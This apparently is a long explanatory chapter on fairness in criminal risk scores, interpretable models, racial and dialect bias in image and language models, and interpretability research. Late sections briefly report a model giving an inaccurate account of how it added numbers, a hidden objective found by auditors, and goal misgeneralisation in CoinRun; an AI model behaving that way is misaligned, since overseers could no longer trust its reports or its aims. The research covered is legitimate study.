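Northpointe based its defence on the last row of the table, which shows the share of flagged people who go on to have the event. This share, called the *positive predictive value* (PPV), was about the same for both groups. A tool with equal PPV across groups satisfies *predictive parity*. ProPublica stood by its findings and reported that Northpointe had said the figures on wrong predictions were of "no practical use to a practitioner in a criminal justice agency".

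This argument has some merit. A judge knows a defendant's score but not the future, so the useful figure is how often people with that score have a new arrest. A false positive rate is calculated among people who turned out to have no new arrest, and nobody can identify them in advance. But other people also have an interest in the tool. A county considering buying it can reasonably ask how many harmless people it will flag, and a defendant who has no intention of reoffending can ask whether their chance of a bad score depends on their race.

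Three criminologists outside the company, Flores, Bechtel and the PSA's co-developer Christopher Lowenkamp, criticised ProPublica more harshly. Their September 2016 paper, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, made five criticisms and reanalysed the data. They said they were not endorsing COMPAS or the use of risk scores in sentencing, but feared that a bad study would ruin a rare chance to reduce imprisonment.

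They first complained that ProPublica had tested the recidivism scales on people awaiting trial, though Northpointe had designed them for people on probation or parole. This is right, but Broward County was using the scales on people awaiting trial, so the complaint is really against the county. They also objected to combining "medium" scores with "high" ones. Larson and colleagues had tried counting only "high" scores, which gave false positive rates of 16 percent for Black defendants and 5 percent for white defendants, a larger ratio than when "medium" was included.

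Flores and colleagues were on firmer ground in saying that a difference in average scores doesn't show that a test is biased, and that the reporters had made too much of a result that narrowly missed statistical significance in a sample of more than 10,000. Neither point touches the false positive rates. Their remaining criticism was that psychologists have accepted standards for detecting bias in tests, which ProPublica had ignored. Under those standards, a test is unbiased if a given score predicts the same result for everyone. On that measure COMPAS did well:

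| Rating | White defendants with a new arrest | Black defendants with a new arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 29 percent | 35 percent |
| Medium | 53 percent | 56 percent |
| High | 73 percent | 75 percent |

If anything, COMPAS was slightly lenient towards Black defendants, who had somewhat more new arrests at every risk level. This takes arrests at face value, though they are an uneven measure of crime. Flores and colleagues were checking for calibration. Their appeal to professional standards shows that calibration is the customary test, but not that it is the only thing a court should care about.

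### Why both sides could be right

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that a short formula connects the two sets of figures. For each group, the formula relates the base rate (*p*), the PPV, the false positive rate (FPR) and the false negative rate (FNR, the share of people with a new arrest whom the tool did not flag).

Take a group of N people. Of these, *p*N have a new arrest, and the tool flags a share (1 − FNR) of them, so the number of correct flags is (1 − FNR) × *p*N. The PPV fixes how many wrong flags come with each correct one. If it is 60 percent, there are two wrong flags for every three correct ones, and in general there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags per correct flag. Multiplying gives the number of false positives. To get the false positive rate, divide by the number of people with no new arrest, which is (1 − *p*)N. N cancels, leaving

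FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, because only the first term of the formula differs between them. The one useful exception is a tool that never flags anyone wrongly. The formula requires no assumptions about COMPAS or how it works.

Here is an invented example with two groups of 1,000 people. In both groups, the tool fails to flag 40 percent of the people who are rearrested, and 60 percent of the people it flags are rearrested.

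| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Have a new arrest | 500 | 300 |
| Of these, flagged | 300 | 180 |
| Flagged in all | 500 | 300 |
| Flagged wrongly | 200 | 120 |
| Have no new arrest | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 40 percent | 17 percent |

The tool wrongly flags more people in group A, and fewer people in that group don't reoffend. Group A therefore has a higher false positive rate, even though the tool treats both groups the same way.

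The Broward figures necessarily fit the formula exactly, so the gap can be broken into its factors. The Black false positive rate was 1.91 times the white one. The difference in base rates alone would multiply it by 1.63, and the slightly higher PPV for Black defendants multiplies it by 0.85. The remaining factor of 1.38 arises because COMPAS flagged 72 percent of the Black defendants who had a new arrest but only 52 percent of the white ones. Base rates therefore explain much of the gap directly, but not all of it. The factor of 1.38 is also what one would expect if one group generally has higher scores and the same cut-off applies to everyone.

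Chouldechova lists three options, each of which gives up one kind of equality between groups. The first is to equalise the PPV and the false positive rates but let the false negative rates differ. In Broward County, that would have meant missing about 70 percent of the Black defendants who went on to have a new arrest, instead of 28 percent. The second is to equalise the false negative rates and accept unequal false positive rates. The third is to equalise both error rates and let the PPV differ, which usually requires a different cut-off for each group. Chouldechova thinks this may sometimes be the best choice.

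Under the third option, being flagged could be stronger evidence of a future arrest in one group than in the other. Suppose the tool in the invented example missed 40 percent of the people who were arrested again and wrongly flagged 30 percent of those who were not, in both groups. Then 67 percent of flagged people in group A would have a new arrest, compared with 46 percent in group B. A judge who knew this would have a good reason to take the label more seriously for group A, which is not what people wanted from a fair tool.

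### The same conflict in the scores themselves

Chouldechova's formula is about labels, so somebody might hope to escape it by giving judges a probability in place of "high" or "low". Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, closed off that route. They set three conditions for a tool that gives each person a probability:

1. *Calibration within groups*. Of the people in each group who get a score of 0.3, 30 percent have the event, and so on for every score.
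2. *Balance for the negative class*. People who don't have the event get the same average score in both groups.
3. *Balance for the positive class*. People who do have the event get the same average score in both groups.

The second and third conditions are versions of equal error rates that need no cut-off. The theorem is that a tool can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the two groups have the same base rate.

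The reason takes only a few lines. Calibration means that a group's average score equals its base rate. Let *x* be the average score of people with no new arrest and *y* the average score of people with one. By the two balance conditions, *x* and *y* are the same in both groups. With base rates of 50 and 30 percent, as in the invented example, this gives

0.5*x* + 0.5*y* = 0.5

0.7*x* + 0.3*y* = 0.3

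In the first equation, *x* and *y* add up to 1. Substituting 1 − *x* for *y* in the second gives 0.4*x* = 0, so *x* is 0 and *y* is 1. Everyone who will not be arrested again must therefore get a score of 0, and everyone who will be must get a score of 1, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates were the same, the two equations would be identical and have many solutions. The simplest is to give everyone the same score, though such a tool would be useless.

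Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version: a tool can nearly meet all three conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the groups' base rates are nearly equal. The theorem covers any way of turning facts into scores, including a judge's instinctive estimates of risk, so getting rid of the software would not remove the conflict.

A gap in false positive rates can't on its own show that Northpointe's formula is biased, since any calibrated but imperfect formula would have produced some gap in the same county. This seriously weakens the way ProPublica presented its finding. But neither result shows that the gap is acceptable, or that it had to be as large as it was. A better predictor would tend to have a smaller one. Both results also take the recorded base rates as given. Chouldechova warns that if police catch offenders from different groups at different rates,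 all of these comparisons may be misleading.

### One cut-off for everybody

If a court has to give something up, one proposal is to give up equal error rates and hold every defendant to the same standard. In *Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) argued for this approach to pretrial detention. If officials think that preventing one violent crime justifies detaining five people, they should detain anyone whose risk of committing one is above 20 percent. Any other rule that detains as many people must release someone riskier to hold someone less risky, so it will allow more crime.

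Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved that the best rule with equal false positive rates is also a cut-off rule, but the cut-off generally differs by race. For example, a court might jail Black defendants at a risk of 20 percent and white defendants at 10 percent. It would then jail a white defendant with a 15 percent risk but release a Black defendant with the same risk. American courts would probably apply their strictest form of review to such a rule.

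They estimated the loss using ProPublica's records on 3,377 people and their own risk model, which ranked people slightly better than COMPAS (an AUC of 0.75 against 0.73). Every rule they compared detained 30 percent of defendants.

| What the rule makes equal across races | Detainees whom a single cut-off would release | Estimated rise in violent crime |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people detained | 17 percent | 9 percent |
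| False positive rate | 14 percent | 7 percent |
| Share detained, among people with a similar number of past convictions | 10 percent | 4 percent |

The single cut-off also had a drawback. It detained 40 percent of Black defendants and 18 percent of white defendants. Among those with no violent arrest, it detained 32 percent of Black defendants and 14 percent of white defendants.

These percentages are less certain than the theorem behind them. They count violent arrests over two years, but pretrial detention lasts only until the case ends, so they probably don't measure the crime that a change of rule would cause before then. They also assume a fixed number of detainees, which no court has to maintain.

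Some critics go further and doubt that equal false positive rates matter at all. The philosopher Robert Long takes this view in a paper subtitled "Against false positive rate equality as a measure of fairness" (Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*). Another invented example shows why somebody might agree. Suppose everyone's true risk of a new arrest is either 10 or 60 percent, the tool estimates it correctly, and a court detains everyone at 60. One group has 100 people at each level, and the other has 20 at 60 percent and 180 at 10. In the first group, the court detains 40 of the 130 people who would have had no new arrest, or 31 percent. In the second, it detains 8 of 170, or 5 percent. These rates differ even though every risk estimate is correct and the court has applied the same rule to everyone. If Long is right, the theorems describe a conflict between an important standard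 and equal false positive rates, which only seemed important.

The example is persuasive, but it assumes that "true risk" is known. COMPAS had to estimate risk from things like past arrests, and calibration is a weak check on whether such estimates are fair. Corbett-Davies and colleagues show this themselves by imagining a dishonest official who wants to release every white defendant. One fifth of each race will reoffend, and the official detains anyone whose estimated risk is above 30 percent. For Black defendants, the official uses all the available records, which give risks of 10, 20 and 40 percent. For white defendants, the official ignores the records and assigns everyone a risk of 20 percent. Both sets of scores are calibrated, because 20 percent of the white defendants do reoffend. Yet the official detains the Black defendants with scores of 40 percent and releases every white defendant,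 however dangerous.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues knew of no evidence that anyone had done this on purpose. A careless developer could get a similar result by leaving out information that is more useful for one group. So Northpointe's defence established less than it seemed to, and an auditor who wants to rule out this kind of unfairness has to check the inputs as well as the scores.

### Is the cost real?

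Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that people who speak of a "cost of fairness" measure it incorrectly. They adjusted a model trained on COMPAS data until it gave low-risk predictions to Black people and to everyone else at almost the same rate. The model's accuracy at predicting the arrests in the data fell by 31 percent for Black people and 4.5 percent for others. But they argue that a model that gets worse at predicting arrests may not get worse at predicting crimes, and could even get better.

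This argument is logically sound. It is strongest for drug offences, where the cited survey estimates indicate that Black people make up about 12.5 percent of illegal drug users but 29 percent of drug arrests.

The evidence that this offsets the loss is much weaker. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai checked the adjusted model against records of who had reoffended within two years. The number of Black people it wrongly rated high risk fell from 63 to 2, while the number it rated low risk who reoffended, according to the records, rose from 107 to 250. (They call the second group "false positives" after earlier using that term for the first.) With only two wrong high-risk ratings left, the model was probably rating hardly anybody high risk, and a model that flags almost no one can easily treat two groups alike. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that many of the extra 143 people might have been harmless,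 but they have no measure of actual offending to show that most were.

The argument is also weaker against Corbett-Davies and colleagues, who counted only violent arrests, which are less likely than drug arrests to exaggerate Black offending. For a score that predicts any arrest, the loss from equalising error rates may well be small or even nonexistent. For a score that predicts violence, there is probably some loss, but nobody knows how large.

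Cofone and Khern-am-nuai's second argument, borrowed from Emily Black and other researchers, is that most prediction problems have many models with about the same accuracy, some of which treat groups less unequally than others. An agency that buys the first accurate model it finds may be accepting a disparity that it could have avoided with little or no loss of accuracy. This doesn't contradict the theorems, which rule out only removing the conflict completely.

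### Was it the right question?

The proofs made it natural to think of fairness as a choice among many definitions. Berk, Heidari and colleagues count at least six kinds of fairness in *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments*. The law professor Sandra Mayson surveys measures of equal treatment and then an even longer list of measures of equal results, in a part of *Bias In, Bias Out* headed "the impossibility of race neutrality".

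Others thought the problem was treating fairness as a choice among statistical definitions. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai quote the AI researcher Timnit Gebru, who said that fairness is "not just about datasets, and it's not just about math", and Anne Washington, who observed that the people who control the algorithms end up defining fairness. Chouldechova, who proved one of the theorems, also calls fairness a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one.

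Chouldechova's own calculations give this argument some support. Suppose a high-risk label adds a fixed amount to a defendant's time in jail. Then, among people who would have had no new arrest, the average racial difference in jail time is the extra time multiplied by the gap in false positive rates, which was 21 percentage points in Broward. If the label adds a year, Black defendants in this group spend on average two and a half months longer in jail than white ones. If it adds a month, the difference is about six days. If the label instead brings help, such as a place on a treatment programme, people flagged by mistake may be better off.

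For years the argument was mostly about the gap, which the theorems show is hard to close, and much less about the extra time, which a legislature can change. Corbett-Davies and colleagues made a similar point in "Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness." Courts could detain fewer people of every race by raising the cut-off, supervise risky defendants in the community, or pay for services that make reoffending less likely. None of these requires deciding which definition of fairness is correct. The critics go too far only if they conclude that the definitions don't matter, because a court that still detains some people based on a score has to choose a cut-off.

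### From fair scores to a single objective

Alignment researchers have their own impossibility theorems, which come from ethics and voting theory and don't depend on base rates. In 2018 the computer scientist Peter Eckersley used such theorems to argue against giving a powerful AI system a single objective to maximise. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, summarises the argument as showing that no single objective can satisfy every reasonable demand on it.

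A well-known puzzle from Derek Parfit illustrates the theorems from ethics. It starts with a world of 1,000 very happy people, each with a wellbeing of 100 on some scale. It is hard to say that the world gets worse if another 1,000 people are added whose lives are worth living but only at 20, and the first 1,000 are unaffected. Sharing out wellbeing so that all 2,000 people have 61 then seems to be an improvement, because the total rises and nobody is badly off. But repeating the two steps often enough produces an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living, and the steps imply that this is better than the original world. Most people accept each step but reject that conclusion. Philosophers have turned puzzles like this into proofs that no ranking of populations can satisfy all of a short list of plausible principles.

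An objective function is a ranking, so a system that maximises one has to break at least one of the principles, and a powerful, consistent system will do so on a large scale. Eckersley proposed leaving the system uncertain about its objective, so that it has no definite ranking to act on in the hard cases. Stuart Russell proposed something similar, but mainly so that machines would defer to people. Eckersley argued that some uncertainty should remain even after the machine has learned everything it can about what people want, because people's own principles conflict.

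Disagreement *between* people causes similar trouble, and the theory applies directly to how developers train chatbots. Suppose three equally large groups of raters compare three answers. The first group ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two thirds of the raters prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. A reward model gives each answer one number, and no three numbers can match all three majority preferences. Either a person or a software default determines which majority is overruled. Großmann reports that Ge and colleagues showed in 2024 that the standard ways of combining people's preferences into a reward can violate basic rules of consistency.

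Later writers disagree about what to do. According to Großmann, Gabriel and Keeling (2025) accept that people's values differ and propose aligning AI with principles that come out of a fair process. Großmann objects that this only moves the problem, because somebody has to define a fair process, and Baum and Slavkovik (2025) make a similar objection to methods that add up people's preferences. The objection is correct but not very damaging, because moving the problem may make it easier. People who disagree about what the law should be often agree on the procedure for voting on it. Großmann also grants Dai and Xiao's (2025) point that developers can manage conflicting goals together without resolving them. Some systems are useful despite having inconsistent objectives, as are some courts.

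The COMPAS debate carries over to AI alignment in one respect, which is that when reasonable criteria conflict, someone chooses between them, even if only by accepting a technical default. Northpointe in effect chose calibration and predictive parity over equal error rates, and this became a public question only after reporters counted the errors. A company that pools its raters' judgements into one reward likewise chooses whose preferences count, even if nobody there discusses it.

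The fairness theorems carry over much less well. They are about a tool that scores members of groups with different base rates. If a bank or a court uses a language model to score people, the theorems apply in full, because the proofs do not depend on where the scores come from. But an agent that writes software or books a trip is not sorting people by risk, so its work has no equivalent of a group's false positive rate. The result from Kleinberg and colleagues therefore does not prove that AI alignment is impossible.

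Better prediction eases the conflict over risk scores, and perfect prediction would end it. But an AI system that could foresee every consequence of its actions would still face Parfit's puzzle, and its raters would still want different things. Großmann points out that people's values may also shift as they live with AI systems, so a system can influence the standard by which they later judge it.

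## What changed when systems learned their own features

The remedy for many of the complaints about COMPAS was to replace it with a formula short enough to read. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who led the attempt to reconstruct the COMPAS violence score, argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that nobody should use an unreadable model for a serious decision if a readable one predicts just as well. Readable models usually predict rearrest as well as unreadable ones. This remedy is much harder to apply to systems that work from images or text.

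### Rules that fit on an index card

A model can be a black box because it is too complicated to follow or because its owner keeps it secret. COMPAS is secret, but Rudin thinks, from its documentation, that people could follow it if Northpointe published it. The secrecy did not protect any special accuracy. A program called CORELS searched the Broward County data for a good short list of rules and produced this one:

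1. If the defendant is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The list is about as accurate as COMPAS. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017), which introduced CORELS, reports that the list's error rates for Black and white defendants are also close to those of COMPAS. Age, sex and past offences are therefore enough to produce much the same racial gap that ProPublica found.

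Under these rules, Brisha Borden's prediction would depend on whether her four juvenile misdemeanours count as prior offences. Her lawyer could easily see that and argue about it in court. Rudin and colleagues point out that anyone who dislikes the list can say exactly what is wrong with it, though they do not recommend that courts use this particular one.

CORELS chooses the rule list with the lowest score, which is the share of past cases the list gets wrong plus a penalty for each rule. With a penalty of 0.01, a new rule must correct at least 1 percent of the cases to be included. There are too many possible lists to check one by one, so the program uses theorems to discard most of them unchecked. On the Broward data, it proved in less than a minute that no list had a lower score.

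Rudin's claim that complicated models are not generally more accurate applies only to structured data with meaningful features, such as age and number of convictions. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (2020) cites several recidivism studies that support it. Short models also leave less room for data-entry errors. If staff mistype 1 percent of answers, about 73 percent of forms with 130 items will contain at least one error, compared with about 3 percent of forms with the three items that the CORELS list needs.

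The usual alternative is to keep the complicated model and build a second, simpler one to explain it. Rudin objects that the second model can match the first one's predictions and still misdescribe how it makes them. Race is correlated with age and criminal record, so an "explanation" of COMPAS could predict many scores from race and imply that a defendant scored high because he is Black, even if the formula never uses race. Rudin thinks ProPublica made roughly this mistake in its regression.

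Alexandra Chouldechova, who had proved one of the fairness theorems, replied in *Transparency and Simplicity in Criminal Risk Assessment* that a simple public formula is not enough, because algorithms inform decisions and do not make them. She also doubted that a simple model makes it easier to spot bias from unrepresentative data. The health care program that predicted costs supports this, since even a one-line public formula would not have revealed that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. Rudin and colleagues answered that readable models have other benefits, such as letting a defendant catch a typing error. Both arguments are right, and a court can ask for both a readable formula and an audit of its results.

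### Seventy-eight good answers

An agency that can choose among many equally accurate models can look for a fair one. But two of those models may give different predictions for the same person, and someone who receives the less favourable prediction has reason to ask why the agency chose that model.

Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, measured how often this happens. They studied RisCanvi, a tool that Catalan prisons have used since 2009 and that weighs 43 facts about a prisoner. Using the records of 17,542 releases, they searched for simple points-based scoring systems that predict whether someone will return to prison under a new sentence within five years. They required that progress in rehabilitation never raise a person's score, and looked for similar error rates across age, sex and nationality groups. They found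 78 systems of nearly equal quality.

They then compared the scores' predictions for 1,881 people released in 2019. Two scores picked at random agreed on 91 percent of people, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70 percent. Most of the disputed cases were close to the cut-off. In theory, agreement could have been much lower. If each score misclassified 35 percent of people and the errors were spread as evenly as possible, two random scores would agree on only about 54 percent of people.

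Arbitrariness was therefore a limited problem in Catalonia. It may be greater elsewhere, because Singh and Castillo's extra requirements ruled out many models, and earlier studies of the COMPAS data found more disagreement. Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk assigned by any of the 78 scores, so that prisoners get the benefit of the doubt. This method wrongly flagged 28 percent of the people who did not return to prison, compared with 43 percent for their basic points score. But it missed 31 percent of those who did return, compared with 17 percent for the basic score.

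The 78 scores agreed about most people even though their weights differed widely. A prisoner who reads that poor education adds five points learns how that tool works, but not that the weight had to be five, since an equally accurate tool might have added far fewer points.

Language models add another kind of arbitrariness. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) examines how much a single model's decisions vary when someone rewords the case or reorders the options. A points score cannot vary in this way because the wording is not one of its inputs.

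### How a network makes its own features

A chest X-ray of 320 by 320 pixels is a grid of 102,400 brightness values. No single value provides any information about disease, so there is no useful list of factors to start from. A neural network has to learn its features from the pixels.

The network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and passes on the total, or zero if the total is negative. Suppose a unit's input is a patch three pixels wide and three high, with weights of −1 for the left column, 0 for the middle and 1 for the right. If the left pixels have a brightness of 0.2 and the right ones 0.9, the total is 3 × 0.9 − 3 × 0.2, or 2.1. For an evenly grey patch, it is 0. The unit therefore detects places where the picture gets brighter from left to right.

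Nobody has to choose those weights. Training starts with random ones and adjusts them as follows:

1. The network processes an X-ray and gives, say, a 30 percent chance of disease.
2. The training program compares this with the label, which says that the patient was ill, and calculates the error.
3. For every weight in the network, it works out how the error would change if that weight were slightly larger.
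4. It moves each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. If the error falls at a rate of 0.2 as a weight of 0.50 grows, and the step size is 0.1, the new weight is 0.52.
5. It repeats the process with other images, often millions of times.

Units in later layers take earlier units' outputs as inputs, so they can combine edges into textures and textures into shapes. A pattern persists if it helps reduce the error, whether or not a doctor would recognise it. Language models learn the same way, except that their inputs are pieces of text and they are first trained to predict the next piece.

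In many image networks, the last layer multiplies a set of numbers by weights and adds them up, as COMPAS does with its subscales. Criminologists named those subscales, but the numbers in an image network are produced by its earlier layers.

A researcher with access can print every weight, but the result isn't a list of factors. Typically, a unit responds to several unrelated things and a concept is spread over many units. Researchers therefore often look for a feature as a *direction*, meaning a pattern of activity across a whole layer. For example, if the pattern for a concept is 0.6 of unit A and 0.8 of unit B, and the units' activities are 5 and 10, the concept's strength is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 10, or 11.

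The PSA's developers left out geography by not asking for an address. To do the same in a neural network, developers would have to find the direction that encodes geography, remove it, and check that no other combination of units encodes the same information.

### A patient's race in an X-ray

Radiologists generally believe that they can't tell a patient's race from an X-ray. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks that predicted patients' self-reported race almost perfectly. The networks worked nearly as well on X-rays from hospitals whose images weren't used in training. The researchers then tested possible explanations.

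| Information available to the model | AUC for predicting race |
|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 0.94 to 0.99 |
| Body-mass index only | 0.52 to 0.55 |
| Diagnoses only | 0.57 to 0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build | 0.64 to 0.65 |
| Chest X-ray with bone density information removed | 0.94 to 0.96 |

None of the obvious candidate features was nearly as predictive as the X-ray itself. In most cases, the networks did almost as well with one ninth of the image as with all of it. They also performed well when the researchers kept only the fine detail, even though the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the picture was an X-ray. The AUC fell to 0.75 when the researchers trained the networks on data with an equal distribution of diseases, which suggests that disease plays some part. But the researchers could not isolate any feature that explained the networks' success.

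Earlier risk tools could carry information about race through listed factors such as ZIP code, which a critic could at least identify. A hospital that wants a "colour-blind" X-ray model has no such list to check. Gichoya and colleagues concluded that removing the information about race might be impossible.

Later work suggests that this was too pessimistic. *Drop the shortcuts* reports that altering training and test images to disguise demographic information made race harder to detect and the diagnoses fairer. The earlier finding also doesn't extend to every kind of image. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that models predicting race from ultrasound videos of the heart were less accurate and did not transfer well between institutions. They seemed to rely on known differences between the patient groups.

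Gichoya and colleagues had trained their networks to find race, so their experiments could not show that a network trained to find disease would use it. Yang, Liu and colleagues came closer in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025). They froze the weights of CheXzero, a model that had learned from X-rays and the accompanying reports without race labels, and trained a logistic regression to predict race from the activity in its second-to-last layer. The regression identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.78, while three experienced radiologists did barely better than chance on the same images.

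CheXzero also missed disease more often in Black patients and in women, and the gaps were larger than the radiologists'. This is consistent with the model using race, but finding information about race in a layer doesn't prove that the diagnosis depends on it. A better test is to remove that information and see whether the gap shrinks, and the results of *Drop the shortcuts* suggest that it does.

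### Judging speakers by dialect

Language models can pick up race from the way people write. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, borrowed the matched guise method from sociolinguistics, in which listeners judge the same content spoken in two dialects. They used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each paired with a translation into standard American English, so that "I be so happy" became "I am so happy". They also used unpaired tweets in the two dialects. Using prompts that never mentioned race, they asked 12 language models what a person who says such a thing tends to be like, and compared the probabilities the models gave to adjectives such as "lazy" and "intelligent".

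The models also judged hypothetical trials in which the only evidence was a text by the defendant. Across the models, the conviction rate was 68.7 percent for defendants who wrote in African American English and 62.1 percent for those who wrote in standard English. When asked to sentence a murderer to life or death, the models chose death in 27.7 percent of cases for African American English and 22.8 percent for standard English. These results show that dialect alone could change the outcome. They provide little evidence of how often a model would err with a real case file, because no court decides cases on a tweet.

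The most important comparison for alignment was between GPT-3 and its successor GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback. The table gives the average favourability of each model's strongest stereotypes, on a scale from −2 to 2.

| | GPT-3, no human feedback | GPT-3.5, with human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| When the prompt named African Americans | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| When only the dialect differed | −1.15 | −1.03 |

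Human feedback made the models much more positive about African Americans when the group was named, but made no significant difference to how they judged African American English. Hofmann and colleagues suggest this is because the people who prepare feedback data know to look for open racism, and common datasets contain no examples that teach equal treatment of dialects. The explanation is plausible, but GPT-3.5 differed from GPT-3 in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of feedback.

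These models are now old, and later results are more mixed. In *Aligning to What?* (2025), every model tested was unfavourable to African Americans even when the prompt named them. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had three newer models rate the paired tweets on 12 traits. The bias was generally greater when a model rated both tweets together, as it might when ranking job applicants, and naming the dialect increased it further. They present the effect of naming the dialect as contrary to Hofmann and colleagues, but naming a dialect is different from naming a group of people, so both results could be right. Training a model to give both tweets the same scores reduced the bias on some traits, though less reliably in side-by-side comparisons.

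The size of the effect is also uncertain. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) tested ten models on descriptions of tenants, neighbours and roommates. African American English raised the probability of a negative adjective by about 17 percent on average. But changing trivial facts, such as whether someone likes red or blue, also moved the scores, and the effect of dialect was only modestly larger. Dialect sometimes raised the probability of both a word and its opposite, such as "dirty" and "clean". Some of what looks like prejudice may therefore come from the models' poor handling of text that was rare in their training. The bias persists in models newer than those of 2024, but a single number for its size would be misleading.

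*Aligned but Blind* (2025) suggests why alignment training might make hidden bias worse. It compares versions of the model Llama 3 70B with and without that training, using word-association tasks and direct questions about stereotypes. When a word such as "black" could mean either a colour or a race, the aligned model was less likely to represent it as a race, and its associations were more biased. Leaving race out of a risk score can likewise shift its influence onto other factors, but the score's developers know they have left it out.

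### Editing a hiring model from the inside

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks studied language models that screen job applicants. Earlier tests had suggested that simply telling a model not to discriminate was enough to remove bias. Karvonen and Marks gave models applications that were identical except for names suggesting different races and sexes. They then made the prompts more realistic by adding a company's name, a description of its culture, and an instruction to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates.

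With these details, commercial and open models consistently favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, with differences in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points. The dialect studies found bias in the opposite direction, but they used a different cue and a different task, so a model that favours a Black applicant's name might still mark down the same person's dialect. The models' written reasoning gave no sign of the bias.

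Karvonen and Marks then changed the open models internally. They measured the average activity in each layer for Black and for white applicants and used the difference between the averages as the direction for race. Whenever a model read an application, they reset its activity along that direction to a fixed middle value. If the averages were 4 and 2, for example, a value of 4.3 or 1.8 would be reset to 3. They did the same for sex. The differences in interview rates fell to less than 2.5 percentage points in every test and usually to less than 1, and the models lost little general ability.

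This is the closest equivalent to removing a factor from the list. It worked in realistic settings even though the directions came from simple, artificial examples, which is good evidence that the models actually used them. But the researchers had to know in advance to look for race and sex, and they needed access to the models' internal activity, which an outside critic of a commercial model doesn't have.

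### Can interpretability replace reading the formula?

Interpretability researchers try to recover some of the information that a published formula would have provided. One method uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network trained to express a model's internal activity as a combination of a few entries from a very large dictionary. Researchers infer an entry's meaning from the texts that activate it. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic extracted up to 34 million entries from a commercial model, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. When they amplified that entry, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

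Other methods trace how features lead to an answer. Jack Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model answered Austin, and they found features for Texas active in the steps leading to that answer. When they replaced these with features for California, the answer changed to Sacramento. They also found that a model, when asked how it had added two numbers, described the method taught in schools rather than the one it had used.

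Rudin's objection to explanations applies to some of this work. Lindsey and colleagues traced features through a simplified replacement for the model, which gave the same output as the original only about half the time. Rudin considered even 90 percent agreement too low to trust. Lindsey and colleagues respond by testing each explanation on the original model, as they did when they swapped Texas for California. This is much stronger evidence than agreement between predictions, and ProPublica could not run a similar test on COMPAS. But Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

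More elaborate methods are not always more useful, either. In 2025 a Google DeepMind team compared ways of detecting harmful requests from a model's internal activity. A simple linear probe, much like the logistic regression Yang and colleagues used to find race, worked better on new kinds of data than sparse autoencoders did. The team then made autoencoder research a lower priority.

By 2026 researchers could often find a concept they were looking for inside a model, and sometimes remove it. Abdullah and Orji describe work by Himelstein and colleagues (2026), who found biased preferences in the hidden layers of ten models before the models produced any output. Alignment training had suppressed these preferences in the models' output without removing them. Interpretability also helped auditors find a hidden objective that a team without access to the model's internals missed.

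These methods can't yet show that a model ignores a factor. Anyone who reads the PSA's table can be certain that marital status adds no points, but a failed search for marital status in a language model might only mean that the search missed it. A court that wants to forbid a factor needs the certainty the table gives, so for predicting rearrest from a short record, Rudin's remedy is still better than any method for inspecting a neural network. But nobody has a list of rules that can read an X-ray or answer a question in ordinary language nearly as well as a neural network can.

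### The coin at the end of the level

A network trained to act can also learn what to aim at. Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts at the left of each level and must get past obstacles and monsters to reach a coin, which earns a reward. During training the coin was always at the far right, and the system became good at the game.

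The researchers then put the coin in random places. The system often ran straight past it to the end of the level, still jumping and dodging competently. In training, getting the coin and going to the far right had earned exactly the same reward. This is called *goal misgeneralisation*, where a "goal" means an outcome that the system's behaviour reliably brings about in varied circumstances, whether or not the system desires it.

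This differs from reward hacking because the CoinRun reward, given only for collecting coins, had no flaw to exploit. A better label solved most of the problem for the health care program, but it would not have helped here. More varied training did help. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in as few as 2 percent of the training levels, the system ignored it much less often. That is encouraging, but the fix requires developers to think of the difference between coins and right-hand walls before training.

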